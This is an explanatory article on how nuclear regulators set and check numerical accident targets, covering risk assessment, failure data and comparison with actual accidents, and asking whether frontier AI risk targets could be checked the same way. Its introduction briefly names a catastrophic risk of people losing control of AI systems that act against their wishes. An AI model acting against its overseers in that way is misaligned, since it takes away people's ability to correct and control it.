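# Why nuclear safety targets could be checked, and whether frontier AI targets can be

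## What were the nuclear safety targets, and what would it take to check one?

A nuclear safety target is a numerical limit on how often a reactor may suffer a severe accident. The best-known American target allows about one accident that damages the reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors in the United States, set out the policy behind such figures in 1986, and regulators in many other countries use similar ones. No reactor has run for 10,000 years, so engineers estimate the accident rate with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model of the plant used to work out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Regulators compare the estimate with the target, but how useful that comparison is depends on whether anyone can check the estimate.

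The same problem arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems that companies build from them. The catastrophic harms at issue could kill very many people or deprive a society of services it depends on. Someone might use a model to make a biological weapon or to bring down power and water supplies with cyberattacks, or people might lose control of AI systems that act against their wishes. A developer or a government could cap the yearly probability of such an event, much as the NRC did for core damage. Setting a cap is easy in either field, but finding out whether it is met is harder, and nuclear engineers spent decades working on that problem.

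### Core damage and large early release

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it still needs cooling, usually by water. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide written for the NRC, defines core damage as the uncovering and heating of the core to the point where engineers would expect severe fuel damage, in enough of the core to harm public health if the radioactive material escaped. The containment building around the reactor may still hold nearly all of that material in. Core damage frequency is the estimated number of such accidents per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year.

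Large early release frequency covers the rarer accidents in which the containment fails or radioactive material bypasses it. A release is "early" if it happens before evacuation or other emergency measures have taken effect, so that people nearby could die of acute radiation injury. Three accidents show how this differs from core damage alone. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the core was heavily damaged, but only about half a terabecquerel (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine escaped. Chernobyl released about 1.2 million terabecquerels almost at once in 1986, and evacuation started more than ten hours later. The release from Fukushima in 2011 was also very large, but it began about 15 hours into the accident, some nine hours after evacuation had started. Siu and colleagues treat Chernobyl as the only large early release on record. Even that takes some judgement, since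 nobody outside the plant died of acute radiation effects.

Neither term has a single agreed definition. Past assessments used different water levels in the reactor to define core damage, and countries disagree about how much radioactivity makes a release "large". Finland and Canada use 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, while the American definition gives no figure. People have to agree on what counts as the event a target limits before they can check the target.

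### The 1986 objectives and the limits that stand in for them

The policy began after the Three Mile Island accident, when a presidential commission told the NRC to spell out its safety philosophy. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety drafted trial figures in 1980, and the NRC issued the final policy statement in August 1986, after public comment and a two-year evaluation.

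The statement contains two health objectives. For an average person living within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents Americans are generally exposed to. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) gives the usual yearly equivalents as 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer. Neither objective covers sabotage. The commissioners thought 0.1% low enough that people living near a plant would have no special cause for concern, but they added that a risk above it would not necessarily be significant.

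Nobody could confirm that a plant met the cancer objective by tracking its neighbours' health. If the 0.1% share comes to 2 deaths per million people a year, the objective allows a plant with 100,000 people living within ten miles to add one cancer death every five years. Other causes of cancer would kill about 200 of those people a year, and that number would ordinarily vary by about 14 from year to year. Even an effect many times larger than the permitted one would be too small to detect against that variation.

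In practice the NRC uses limits on the frequency of events inside the plant, which are easier to calculate. The limit for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a proxy for the cancer objective, and the limit for a large early release is 1 in 100,000, a proxy for the prompt-death objective. The commissioners endorsed the core damage figure as a useful benchmark in 1990. In 1997 the staff proposed both as guidelines for judging changes that owners wanted to make to their plants. If a plant exceeded either limit, its owner could propose only changes that did not raise the relevant frequency. The staff had used existing risk assessments to calculate a release limit that would keep a plant within the prompt-death objective without being unduly strict. Meeting that limit therefore shows that the neighbours are protected to the promised degree only if those assessments described releases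 and their effects correctly.

The 1986 statement also proposed a limit of 1 in a million per reactor-year for any "large release", and the staff tried for several years to define the term. They gave up in 1993 after finding that, however they defined it, the limit would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to serve.

These numbers are less binding than the word "limit" suggests. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, reminded the commissioners that the 1986 statement was not a regulation, although it had influenced many regulatory actions. He recommended a revised version, but the commissioners declined to issue it, and as of August 2025 the text had not changed since 1986. The working limits are still in use. A rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would let plant owners cite both frequencies when they argue that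 a change needs no prior approval, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Gordon and colleagues found that 1 in 100,000 is a common benchmark for core damage abroad, but that the Netherlands sets a limit of 1 in a million and the regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden specify no number.

### Why counting accidents cannot settle the matter

The obvious way to check a limit on accidents is to count accidents. Suppose that core damage strikes independently and at a constant rate, λ, per reactor-year. The probability of seeing no accident in T reactor-years is then e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, a regulator needs an accident-free record so long that reactors running exactly at the limit would produce it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, so T ≈ 3/λ. For a limit of 1 in 10,000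 that comes to

3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 reactor-years.

A fleet of 100 reactors, roughly the size of the American fleet, would need to run for 300 years (30,000 reactor-years) without a core damage accident to show that it meets the core damage limit. One accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 reactor-years. The same fleet would need 3,000 years without a large early release to show that it meets the limit on those releases. A single reactor would need three million years without core damage to show that it meets the Dutch core damage limit. When Siu and colleagues did their count, ordinary water-cooled reactors in the United States had accumulated about 3,840 reactor-years, and all reactors worldwide about 15,000.

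A shorter record leaves much uncertainty about whether a fleet met its target. A fleet of 100 reactors running for 40 years accumulates 4,000 reactor-years. If every reactor is exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one core damage accident is 33%, so an accident would hardly prove that the fleet had missed its target. If every reactor is three times worse than the limit, there is still a 30% chance of no accident, so a clean record would hardly prove that the fleet had met it. Counting accidents does reveal much larger failures, since at a hundred times the limit the same fleet would damage a core about once a year.

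The calculation also treats a year at one reactor as interchangeable with a year at another, a problem that waiting for more data would not solve. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that the cases are alike enough for the record of some to be evidence about the others. Suppose a laundry has 50 washing machines of the same model, bought together and used in the same way. If two break down in the first year, the owner can reasonably estimate the yearly risk for any one machine at about 1 in 25, because nothing distinguishes one from another. If the owner then replaces half of them with a new model, the old record is a poor guide to the new machines, however many years it covers.

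Siu and colleagues argue that whole plants can't be treated as exchangeable, because the risk at each depends heavily on its design, site and operation, and because owners have kept improving their plants in response to accidents and risk studies. Recent estimates of core damage frequency for 61 American reactors ran from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a 25-fold spread. With differences between plants, a fleet can meet a limit on average while one plant far exceeds it. If 99 reactors had a core damage frequency of 1 in 20,000 and the hundredth had one of 1 in 500, the average would still be under the limit of 1 in 10,000, though the hundredth reactor would exceed it twentyfold. Accidents add the most to the operating record, but they also usually lead to changes across the industry that make the earlier record less relevant.

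Exchangeability is a much better assumption for individual components. Two motor-driven pumps are much more alike than two power stations, and Siu and colleagues judge the assumption approximately valid for components.

### Three kinds of checking

No living person could confirm the core damage limit by counting outcomes, but there are two other ways to check it. One is to test the parts that go into the estimate. The other is to have an independent reviewer reproduce the estimate from its documentation.

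Testing the parts works because parts fail far more often than plants do. Suppose an assessment assumes that an emergency diesel generator fails to start less than once in 100 attempts. By the same arithmetic, about 300 starts without a failure would support that with 95% confidence. A fleet with 200 such generators, each tested monthly, makes 2,400 attempts a year, so 300 attempts take less than two months. When the NRC compared component failure rates from operating experience with the values in earlier risk assessments, the two were generally consistent. Siu and colleagues find this unsurprising, because analysts derive the values from operating experience. But even if every generator figure is right, the analysts may have overlooked a flood that would disable all the generators together.

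A reviewer who reproduces the estimate can catch some of those errors. If the assessment is well documented, the reviewer can trace how the inputs lead to the result and vary an assumption to see how much the result changes. When two teams reach the same figure, their agreement is good evidence that it follows from the model and the data, but weaker evidence that the model is complete, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

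Under the 1986 policy, analysts compare the target with the mean of their estimates, which averages over their uncertainty about the true rate. Siu and colleagues give the example of an analyst who is 90% sure that a plant's core damage frequency lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. If the distribution has the usual skewed shape, its mean is about 2.7 in 100,000. The plant comfortably meets the target of 1 in 10,000, even though the analyst still sees a 5% chance that the true rate is above it.

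A target is checkable if evidence could show an independent reviewer whether a plant meets it. For rare accidents, that evidence has to come mostly from tests of parts and from review. Siu and colleagues write that reactor risk models deal with accidents too rare for statistics to validate, and that the NRC's confidence in the models comes from the data behind their components, from repeated reviews, and from inspections and studies of operating events that have exposed faults in the models.

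That sort of confidence needed particular conditions, and nuclear power had four of them to a useful degree. Plants changed little from year to year, so an assessment still described the plant when people relied on it. Parts failed often enough, in service or in tests, for engineers to estimate failure rates. Decades of operation showed which disturbances happen and how equipment and crews cope with them. Engineers also had mature methods for combining all this into a single estimate, chiefly event trees, which diagram how accidents unfold, and fault trees, which diagram how systems fail.

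The commissioners of 1986 did not think that these conditions were fully in place. They wrote that better methods of risk assessment and a growing stock of data made numerical objectives feasible for limited purposes, but they called the objectives "aiming points" because the methods were still uncertain and the data had gaps. Some of those gaps came from what their statement, quoted in the NRC history, called a "direct lack of severe accident experience". Analysts were unsure how a melting core would behave, how radioactive material would move through the plant and what loads a containment would have to bear. Four years later, assessments suggested that a sample of plants did better than the health objectives required. The commissioners still told their staff not to turn the objectives into licensing requirements, because the uncertainties in the results were too large.

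## How do engineers calculate the chance of a reactor accident that has hardly ever happened?

Engineers calculate the chance of core damage by breaking the accident down into smaller events, most of them common enough to count. Power lines fail, generators do not start and operators make mistakes, even at plants that have never come close to damaging a core. Siu and colleagues trace the approach to a 1967 proposal by F. R. Farmer, a British safety engineer. Farmer wanted analysts to consider the whole range of accidents and give each a probability, instead of sorting them into "credible" ones that a plant must withstand and "incredible" ones that its designers could ignore. The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first full assessment of this kind.

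### From a power cut to a damaged core

Engineers start with an initiating event, a disturbance such as a burst pipe, a fire or the loss of outside electricity. They then draw an event tree, which splits at each safeguard into one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is a possible course of the accident, ending either with the plant safely shut down or with core damage. Engineers calculate the yearly frequency of a path by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along it.

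The plant in this example is invented, and so are the numbers. It has two backup diesel generators, either of which could power the cooling pumps alone. The plant loses outside power 0.05 times a year, or once every 20 years on average. Each generator fails 1% of the times it is needed. If both fail, the crew has a few hours to restore power before the core overheats, and in 10% of cases it does not do so in time.

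| After the plant loses outside power | Calculation | Times per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.05 × 0.9999 | 49,995 |
| Both generators fail, but power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.0001 × 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Both generators fail and power returns too late (core damage) | 0.05 × 0.0001 × 0.1 | 0.5 |

The answer is 5 core damage accidents in 10 million reactor-years.

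Engineers have to estimate each probability given what has already happened on that path. A hurricane that brings down the power lines may also flood a generator and block the roads that repair crews need. Using failure rates from ordinary days would then underestimate the chance of the accident.

The 1% for each generator comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. The analyst writes "generator supplies no power" at the top and lists the possible causes below it. The generator might not start, might start and then stop, or might be out of service for maintenance. Any one of these is enough, so they join at an "or" gate, where the analyst can add the probabilities if they are small. If they are 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.2%, the total is about 1%. The plant loses all backup power only if both generators fail, so their trees meet at an "and" gate, where the analyst multiplies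 the probabilities if the failures are independent. Generators also depend on fuel, cooling and control power. Each of these gets its own branches, which continue down to parts that have failure records.

A full assessment contains thousands of accident sequences. Engineers add up the frequencies of those that end in core damage to get the plant's core damage frequency, which regulators compare with the limit of 1 in 10,000. The individual sequences also help engineers see where the risk comes from. Engineers learned from the 1975 study that a small pipe break could contribute more to the risk than the large break that plants had to be designed for. Later assessments drew their attention to blackouts like the one in the example.

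### Failures that backups share

Multiplying 1% by 1% assumes that one generator's failure does not make the other's more likely. But a supplier may have delivered contaminated fuel for both, or a technician may have made the same wrong adjustment to both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail for the same reason.

Suppose that 5% of each generator's failures are shared ones that disable both. The chance of a shared failure is then 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. The other 0.95% is independent, so the chance that the generators fail separately at the same time is 0.0095 × 0.0095, or about 0.009%. The frequency of core damage becomes

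0.05 × (0.0005 + 0.00009) × 0.1 ≈ 0.000003.

That is about 3 in a million reactor-years, six times the earlier answer, although each generator is as reliable as before. Shared failures now account for about 85% of the risk. If they disable all three machines, adding a third identical generator cuts the frequency only from 3 to 2.5 in a million. If all failures were independent, it would cut the frequency a hundredfold, from 0.5 in a million to 5 in a billion. The owner might do better with a different make of generator in another building, with its own fuel.

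So the result depends heavily on the shared fraction, which engineers have to estimate from a small number of events. The NRC finds these events by screening reports of equipment failures, and its contractors turn them into estimates. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, explain the usual measure, called an alpha factor. In a group of m redundant components, it is

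α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m),

where n_k is the number of failure events that disabled exactly k of them. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the estimate of α_2 is about 1.1%, so roughly one failure event in 90 disables two pumps. Because each of those events counts as two pump failures, about 2% of pump failures are shared. With 2% in place of 5%, the generator example gives 1.5 in a million, still three times the answer for independent failures.

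How often a failure disables two pumps depends heavily on its cause. When something in the pumps' surroundings was to blame, about 3.5% of events disabled two pumps, compared with 1.9% for human error and 1.5% for faults in design or manufacture. The type of equipment matters too. Analysts used to start from one generic estimate for everything. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre that works for the NRC, then made separate starting estimates for different types of equipment. These were two to three times higher than the generic estimate for strainers, which keep debris out of the cooling water, and 40 to 70% lower for pumps and generators.

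These estimates are getting harder to make. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and the whole group of components failed in just two of those 13. Having fewer failures is good for the plants, but it leaves analysts with less evidence about events that can disable several backups at once. The researchers think they may need a new method to get meaningful estimates.

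One remedy is to pool records across countries. The International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange gives its members data for estimating shared failures. Most Korean risk assessments had relied on generic values. *Estimation of the Alpha Factor Parameters for the Emergency Diesel Generators*, from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, instead used the exchange to make estimates for the generators at one reactor, Ulchin 3. Pooling provides more events, but it assumes that generators in other countries fail together for the same reasons and about as often.

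### Failure records for parts

American plants report equipment failures, along with the number of starts and running hours, to a database run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory review the entries, correct suspect ones and publish pooled estimates. The NRC uses these estimates in its own plant models, and Ma's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* reports that the industry also uses them widely. The pooled results are public, including the counts of failures and attempts, but only the NRC and members of the institute can see the underlying records. An outside reviewer can therefore repeat the arithmetic but cannot check whether a failure was classified correctly.

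*Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) gives estimates based on data from 2006 to 2020. These were still the latest full set in July 2026.

| Failure | Failures / attempts | Mean estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency diesel generator does not start | 136 / 61,363 | 0.22% | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| Standby motor-driven pump does not start | 227 / 410,593 | 0.059% | 0.011% to 0.14% |
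| Motor-operated valve does not open or close | 346 / 593,626 | 0.064% | 0.014% to 0.14% |
| Standby turbine-driven pump does not start | 105 / 22,512 | 0.53% | 0.05% to 1.5% |

A generator also has to keep running. In the 2021 tables, the chance of failure is about 0.33% in the first hour and about 0.12% in each hour after that. Over a full day, the chance that a generator either does not start or stops early is about 3%. The 1% in the example lies between this figure and the chance that the generator does not start.

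If failures were independent, two generators with a 3% failure rate would both fail on about 0.1% of occasions. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) evaluated the NRC's fault trees for emergency power at 93 American reactors. At plants where one of two generators has to work for 24 hours, the mean probability that the system fails was about 0.3%, three times as high. The fault trees also cover failures with a shared cause, maintenance outages and the equipment that generators depend on, such as cooling systems and circuit breakers. The 0.3% figure does not include human error.

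Pooling works for parts because plants use large numbers of similar machines for similar jobs and test them regularly. The pump figure in the table covers 1,311 pumps. The laboratory separates pumps that normally stand idle from those that normally run, and it estimates how much failure rates vary between plants. That variation largely explains the wide range for turbine-driven pumps. Whether the machines in a pool are similar enough still depends on how analysts group them. Three backup generators driven by combustion turbines failed to start 21 times in 419 attempts, and the mean estimate of their failure probability is 7%, about 30 times that for ordinary emergency diesels. A single estimate for all backup generators would be much too low for those three.

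Old data can mislead in the same way, because equipment and maintenance improve. The laboratory's earlier updates used records going back to 1998, but the latest one uses only the most recent 15 years. The NRC's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* presents the 15-year period as a compromise between describing current performance and having enough data. Many initiating events are so rare that analysts had to use older records.

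A routine test may also differ from a real emergency. In 2021, Ma and colleagues excluded test results for relief valves, which let out steam or water when the pressure gets too high, and counted only the occasions when a plant needed the valve to work. Their estimates therefore reflect real conditions but are based on far fewer cases.

The example needs one more input, the chance that power does not return in time. The NRC's *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases* includes estimates of this chance based on past power cuts.

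Estimates of human error are less well supported than estimates of equipment failure, because crews rarely face a real emergency. Analysts use simulator exercises, research on why people make mistakes, and expert judgement. They usually start with a basic error rate for a type of task and raise it for stress, confusing instruments or lack of time. For example, they might raise the rate for missing a step from 1 in 1,000 in calm conditions to 1 in 100 during a blackout, but there haven't been enough blackouts to check that adjustment. Some researchers have built models that simulate the plant and its crew as an accident develops. Siu and colleagues reported in 2016 that no regulatory decision had yet relied on one.

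### Updating an estimate

Analysts combine old and new evidence with Bayesian updating. They start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about a failure rate before they see the new data, and then adjust it to fit the data. When they know little in advance, they often use the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that lets the data dominate. For failures per attempt, it amounts to starting the count with half a failure and half a success:

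estimate = (failures + 0.5) / (attempts + 1).

Suppose a type of valve fails 4 times in 800 attempts. The plain ratio is 0.5%. The Jeffreys estimate adds half a failure and one attempt, which gives 4.5 / 801, or about 0.56%. The calculation also gives a range, here about 0.2% to 1%. The added half failure matters most when no failures have been recorded. Check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, opened every time in 44,791 recorded attempts. The plain ratio would imply that they never fail, while the Jeffreys estimate is about 1 failure in 90,000 attempts.

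A plant can use the industry figures as its prior and update them with its own record. Suppose its diesel generators failed to start twice in 100 attempts, about nine times the industry rate. The published distribution for diesels carries as much weight as about 24 failures in 10,700 attempts, so the plant's estimate rises only from 0.22% to 0.24%. Yet a plant whose diesels failed at the industry rate would have a record this bad only about 2% of the time. The plant may have been unlucky, or it may have a real problem that barely shows in the estimate. With the same record for turbine-driven pumps, the estimate would rise from 0.53% to nearly 1%, because the failure rates of those pumps vary more between plants, so the prior carries less weight.

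When data are scarce, the estimate can depend heavily on the choice of prior. In pressurised water reactors, the most common American type, safety valves open to relieve excessive pressure in the main cooling circuit. They must then close again to stop coolant escaping. Records from 1988 to 2020 contain only four real demands on these valves, and the valve failed to close in two of them. A Jeffreys prior would give a failure rate of 50%. The published estimate is about 4%, which implies a prior with a mean of just under 1%. Four cases are too few to establish which figure is closer to the truth, so a reviewer would have to examine the evidence behind the prior.

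### How well the inputs held up

Component failure rates in risk assessments broadly matched operating experience, as expected, since analysts derive the rates from that experience. Comparing whole systems is a harder test, because analysts calculate a system's reliability using a fault tree. Checking the result against the system's actual record could expose a missing cause or a poor estimate of shared failures. The NRC made this comparison for five types of system. Siu and colleagues report that the two sets of estimates were reasonably consistent for four of them, and that a shortage of operating data hampered the comparison for the fifth.

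Early estimates of how often initiating events occur were less accurate. Analysts relied on expert judgement for many of these frequencies, and the experts' figures turned out to be higher than later statistics supported. In the generator example, if the true frequency of power cuts were 0.025 a year instead of 0.05, the calculated risk would be twice the real one. Overestimating a risk can lead a plant to spend money on the wrong hazard. Siu and colleagues argue that an assessment should be as realistic as possible, and that regulators should add any safety margin openly when they make a decision.

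### How uncertain the answer is

Because of chance variation, even someone who knew a generator's exact failure rate could not say whether it would start tomorrow. State-of-knowledge uncertainty is uncertainty about the rate itself, and more data can reduce it. To see how it affects core damage frequency, analysts give each input a range of possible values. A computer draws one value for each input, uses the trees to calculate a core damage frequency, and repeats the process many times. Analysts often report the 5th and 95th percentiles of the resulting distribution, and they put a 90% probability on the true frequency lying between them.

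The computer has to use the same draw for parts that share an uncertain rate. Suppose both generators share a failure rate that is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average rate is still 1%, but the average chance that both fail is 0.018% instead of 0.01%, even with no common-cause failures. Analysts who treated the two rates as separate unknowns would understate this risk by almost half.

Siu and colleagues examined assessments from the 1980s. In most of them, the 95th percentile for total core damage frequency was at least about ten times the 5th. The uncertainty for a single accident sequence can be much larger, but it partly averages out when analysts add up the frequencies of many sequences.

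The analyst mentioned earlier, with a 90% range from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below 1 in 100,000, the median. The mean of 2.7 in 100,000 is higher because large values pull it upwards, and the analyst sees only a 24% chance that the true frequency exceeds it. For this type of distribution, known as lognormal,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2),

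where σ measures the spread, here about 1.4. If the analyst knew less and put the 95th percentile at 3 in 10,000 with the same median, the mean would rise to about 8.5 in 100,000, just under the American limit. Comparing the mean with the target therefore penalises ignorance to some extent, but only the ignorance that analysts have put into the distribution.

The width of the distribution also depends on conventions. Idaho National Laboratory once used a vague prior for some components so that plants could easily override it with their own data. It stopped because, according to Ma and colleagues in 2021, the prior made the final core damage frequency too uncertain. That may well have been sensible, but a narrower range does not always come from better evidence. Many recent estimates have no range at all. Siu and colleagues found that American owners usually leave it out of the figures they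 submit when they ask to change or relicense a plant.

Published ranges generally reflect uncertainty about the inputs and leave out errors in the model itself. Analysts usually handle model errors by changing an assumption and rerunning the calculation. For a 1990 NRC study of five plants, they calculated earthquake risk with two rival sets of estimates of how often strong shaking occurs, and reported the results separately. Readers can then see how much the result depends on a disputed assumption, but not how likely each version is to be right.

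Scenarios that nobody has modelled are even harder to account for. Assessments usually leave out sabotage and the ageing of equipment, and analysts cannot put a range on accidents they have not thought of. The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) rightly notes that such uncertainties come from limits in our knowledge, which a risk assessment often exposes but does not create. But an assessment exposes them only if analysts look in the right place. For years analysts concentrated on reactors at full power. Then a French study around 1990 suggested that core damage during shutdown or at low power could, under some conditions, be about as frequent. An assessment limited to full power could therefore have missed as much as half of a plant's risk, and its percentile range would not have reflected the omission.

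## Did the calculated accident rates agree with real accidents?

If core damage happens much more often than the assessments predict, the models have left something out or the inputs are wrong. The calculated rates fit the American record reasonably well, but they fit the worldwide record badly unless some accidents are excluded. The NRC and its critics disagree about whether excluding them is fair.

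### The first estimate and its reviewers

The first calculated rate tested this way came from the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of about 60 people, who spent three years and about $4 million on it. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty factor of five in either direction (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000). Reactors of the kind they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule used earlier (3 divided by the number of reactor-years), that record could show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 67. The team's estimate was about 300 times lower than that limit, so it depended almost entirely on the models.

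The executive summary, the part most people read, compared reactors with other dangers. It put the chance of an accident at any of 100 running plants killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million per year, the same as for a meteorite. That comparison left out later deaths from cancer.

Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, and in 1977 the agency appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Some had criticised the study and others had defended it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the calculated rate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error range was too narrow. Some of the study's assumptions exaggerated the risk, such as giving little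 credit to crews who improvise in an emergency. Other weaknesses, such as its poor treatment of common-cause failures, probably hid some of the risk, and the reviewers had no way to weigh these errors against each other.

Lewis and colleagues singled out a calculation about control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. Each rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts, and Rasmussen's team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. If rods fail independently, that chance is 1 in a trillion. If 1% of failures affect every rod, it is 1 in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which is 1 in a billion. The ordinary average would have been about 1 in 2 million, or 500 times higher, and the team had no evidence that favoured either kind of average. Lewis and colleagues would have preferred upper and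 lower bounds to a single number. They also cited a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany in which operators found the whole shutdown system out of action. One such failure in 659 reactor-years implied a failure probability four to five times the study's figure.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the study might have missed. Some thought that unidentified accidents could raise the risk by a small factor at most. Frank von Hippel, another physicist in the group, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown. In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the study's findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

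In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review, withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, and said it did not regard the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. Whenever staff used the figure to compare nuclear power with other dangers, they had to mention how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below the values set by experience. The commissioners still supported wider use of risk assessment where the data were good enough.

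Others thought the study had been too pessimistic. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, the American research company Science Applications, Inc. compared the Lewis review with earlier ones by the electricity industry's research institute. The company agreed that the error range was too narrow, by a factor of 13, but concluded that the estimate itself was most likely 12 times too high.

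Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. By then, American reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years. At the study's central rate, the chance of a core melt within 500 reactor-years is about 2.5%, and at the top of its range about 12%. The accident gave reason to suspect that the rate was too low, but one event could not prove it.

The study did better at predicting what kind of accident to expect. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed heavily to the risk. At Three Mile Island, the plant lost its normal supply of feedwater, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators made mistakes. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC paid too little attention to such accidents in its research and regulation. Investigators of the accident then urged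 the agency to make more use of risk assessment, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006). Rasmussen's study gained influence because it had identified the right weaknesses, even though the NRC had just disowned its headline number.

### Comparing the rates with the world's accidents

After Fukushima, several researchers estimated the core damage rate by dividing the number of accidents by the reactor-years of operation. Siu and colleagues collected their results, which range from about 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000 per reactor-year. The estimates differ twentyfold mostly because the researchers made different decisions about what to count. One researcher counted 11 accidents, several of them at early or unusual reactors, in 14,400 reactor-years, a rate of 8 in 10,000. The same researcher later dropped the doubtful cases, leaving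 six accidents in 15,400 reactor-years, or 4 in 10,000. Another estimate counts the three meltdowns at Fukushima as a single accident and gets 2 in 10,000. The highest estimate divides those three meltdowns by the 1,900 reactor-years of boiling-water reactors with similar containments.

Recent assessments of American plants average about 5 in 100,000. Water-cooled reactors in the United States have had one core damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues estimate from this record a rate of about 3 in 10,000, with a 90% range from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000. The average from the assessments is six times lower than that estimate but well inside the range. The comparison also works in the other direction. If the assessments are right on average, the expected number of accidents is

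3,840 × 0.00005 = 0.19,

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.19), or about 17%. A single accident is therefore unsurprising.

The same rate predicts 15,400 × 0.00005 = 0.77 accidents worldwide. The formula assumes that accidents are independent, so the three Fukushima meltdowns, which had the same cause, should count as one. That leaves four accidents instead of six: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima and Fermi 1, an experimental sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. The chance of four or more at that rate is only 0.8%.

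That result changes a great deal with the choice of accidents and of the predicted rate:

| Accidents counted | Number | Chance of at least that many at 5 in 100,000 | Chance at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima | 2 | 18% | 46% |
| The same plus Chernobyl | 3 | 4% | 20% |
| The same plus Fermi 1 | 4 | 0.8% | 7% |
| All four, with Fukushima as three accidents | 6 | 0.02% | 0.5% |

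The last column uses the approximate average from American assessments of the mid-1990s. This is arguably the fairer comparison, because the recent assessments describe plants after decades of improvements, and much of the world's operating experience predates those improvements. At the 1990s rate, four accidents are somewhat surprising but no longer extraordinary. But the average fell between the 1990s and the 2010s partly because analysts refined their models, and Siu and colleagues do not say how much of the fall came from safer plants.

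The first row is biased in favor of the assessments because it leaves out the accidents at Chernobyl and Fermi 1 but counts the accident-free years of other reactors like those two. A consistent comparison would also leave out those years.

### Whether foreign accidents count

Siu and colleagues object to basing accident rates on past accidents, because this treats plants as interchangeable across the world and over time. They consider the resulting rates too coarse for regulatory decisions. The NRC's staff gave the same answer when a member of the public objected that the owner of Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had not based its accident rate on direct experience.

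The objection is convincing for Chernobyl, where the reactor was a Soviet type whose power could surge when its cooling water boiled. No American utility has ever run one. The objection is less convincing for Fukushima, where the reactors were of an American design also used in the United States. The NRC can still point to differences in sites and regulation, but it then has to show that American plants were better protected against rare natural disasters. The world count cannot show this, and neither can an assessment that uses a poor estimate of how often such disasters happen.

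The NRC's argument also rules out evidence of safe operation. If foreign reactors are too different from American plants for their accidents to count, their accident-free years cannot count either. If the changes made after Three Mile Island are a reason to exclude that accident, the years of safe operation before it must also be excluded. The record that remains is short. Owners respond to every serious accident with further changes, so the NRC could give the same reply after the next one, and experience could then never be used to show that the assessments were wrong.

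Engineers were using a version of this argument before any of the three famous accidents. The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study warned against multiplying its accident rate by 1,000 reactors to find the chance of a meltdown in 2000, because later plants would probably be safer. That was reasonable, but it meant the estimate applied to a fleet that would soon be out of date.

Siu and colleagues concede that a large gap between worldwide accident counts and the assessments, together with knowledge of how the accidents happened, should prompt analysts to re-examine their usual practices. According to the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, the NRC had acknowledged in a 1984 report that there were too few data to validate the estimates directly.

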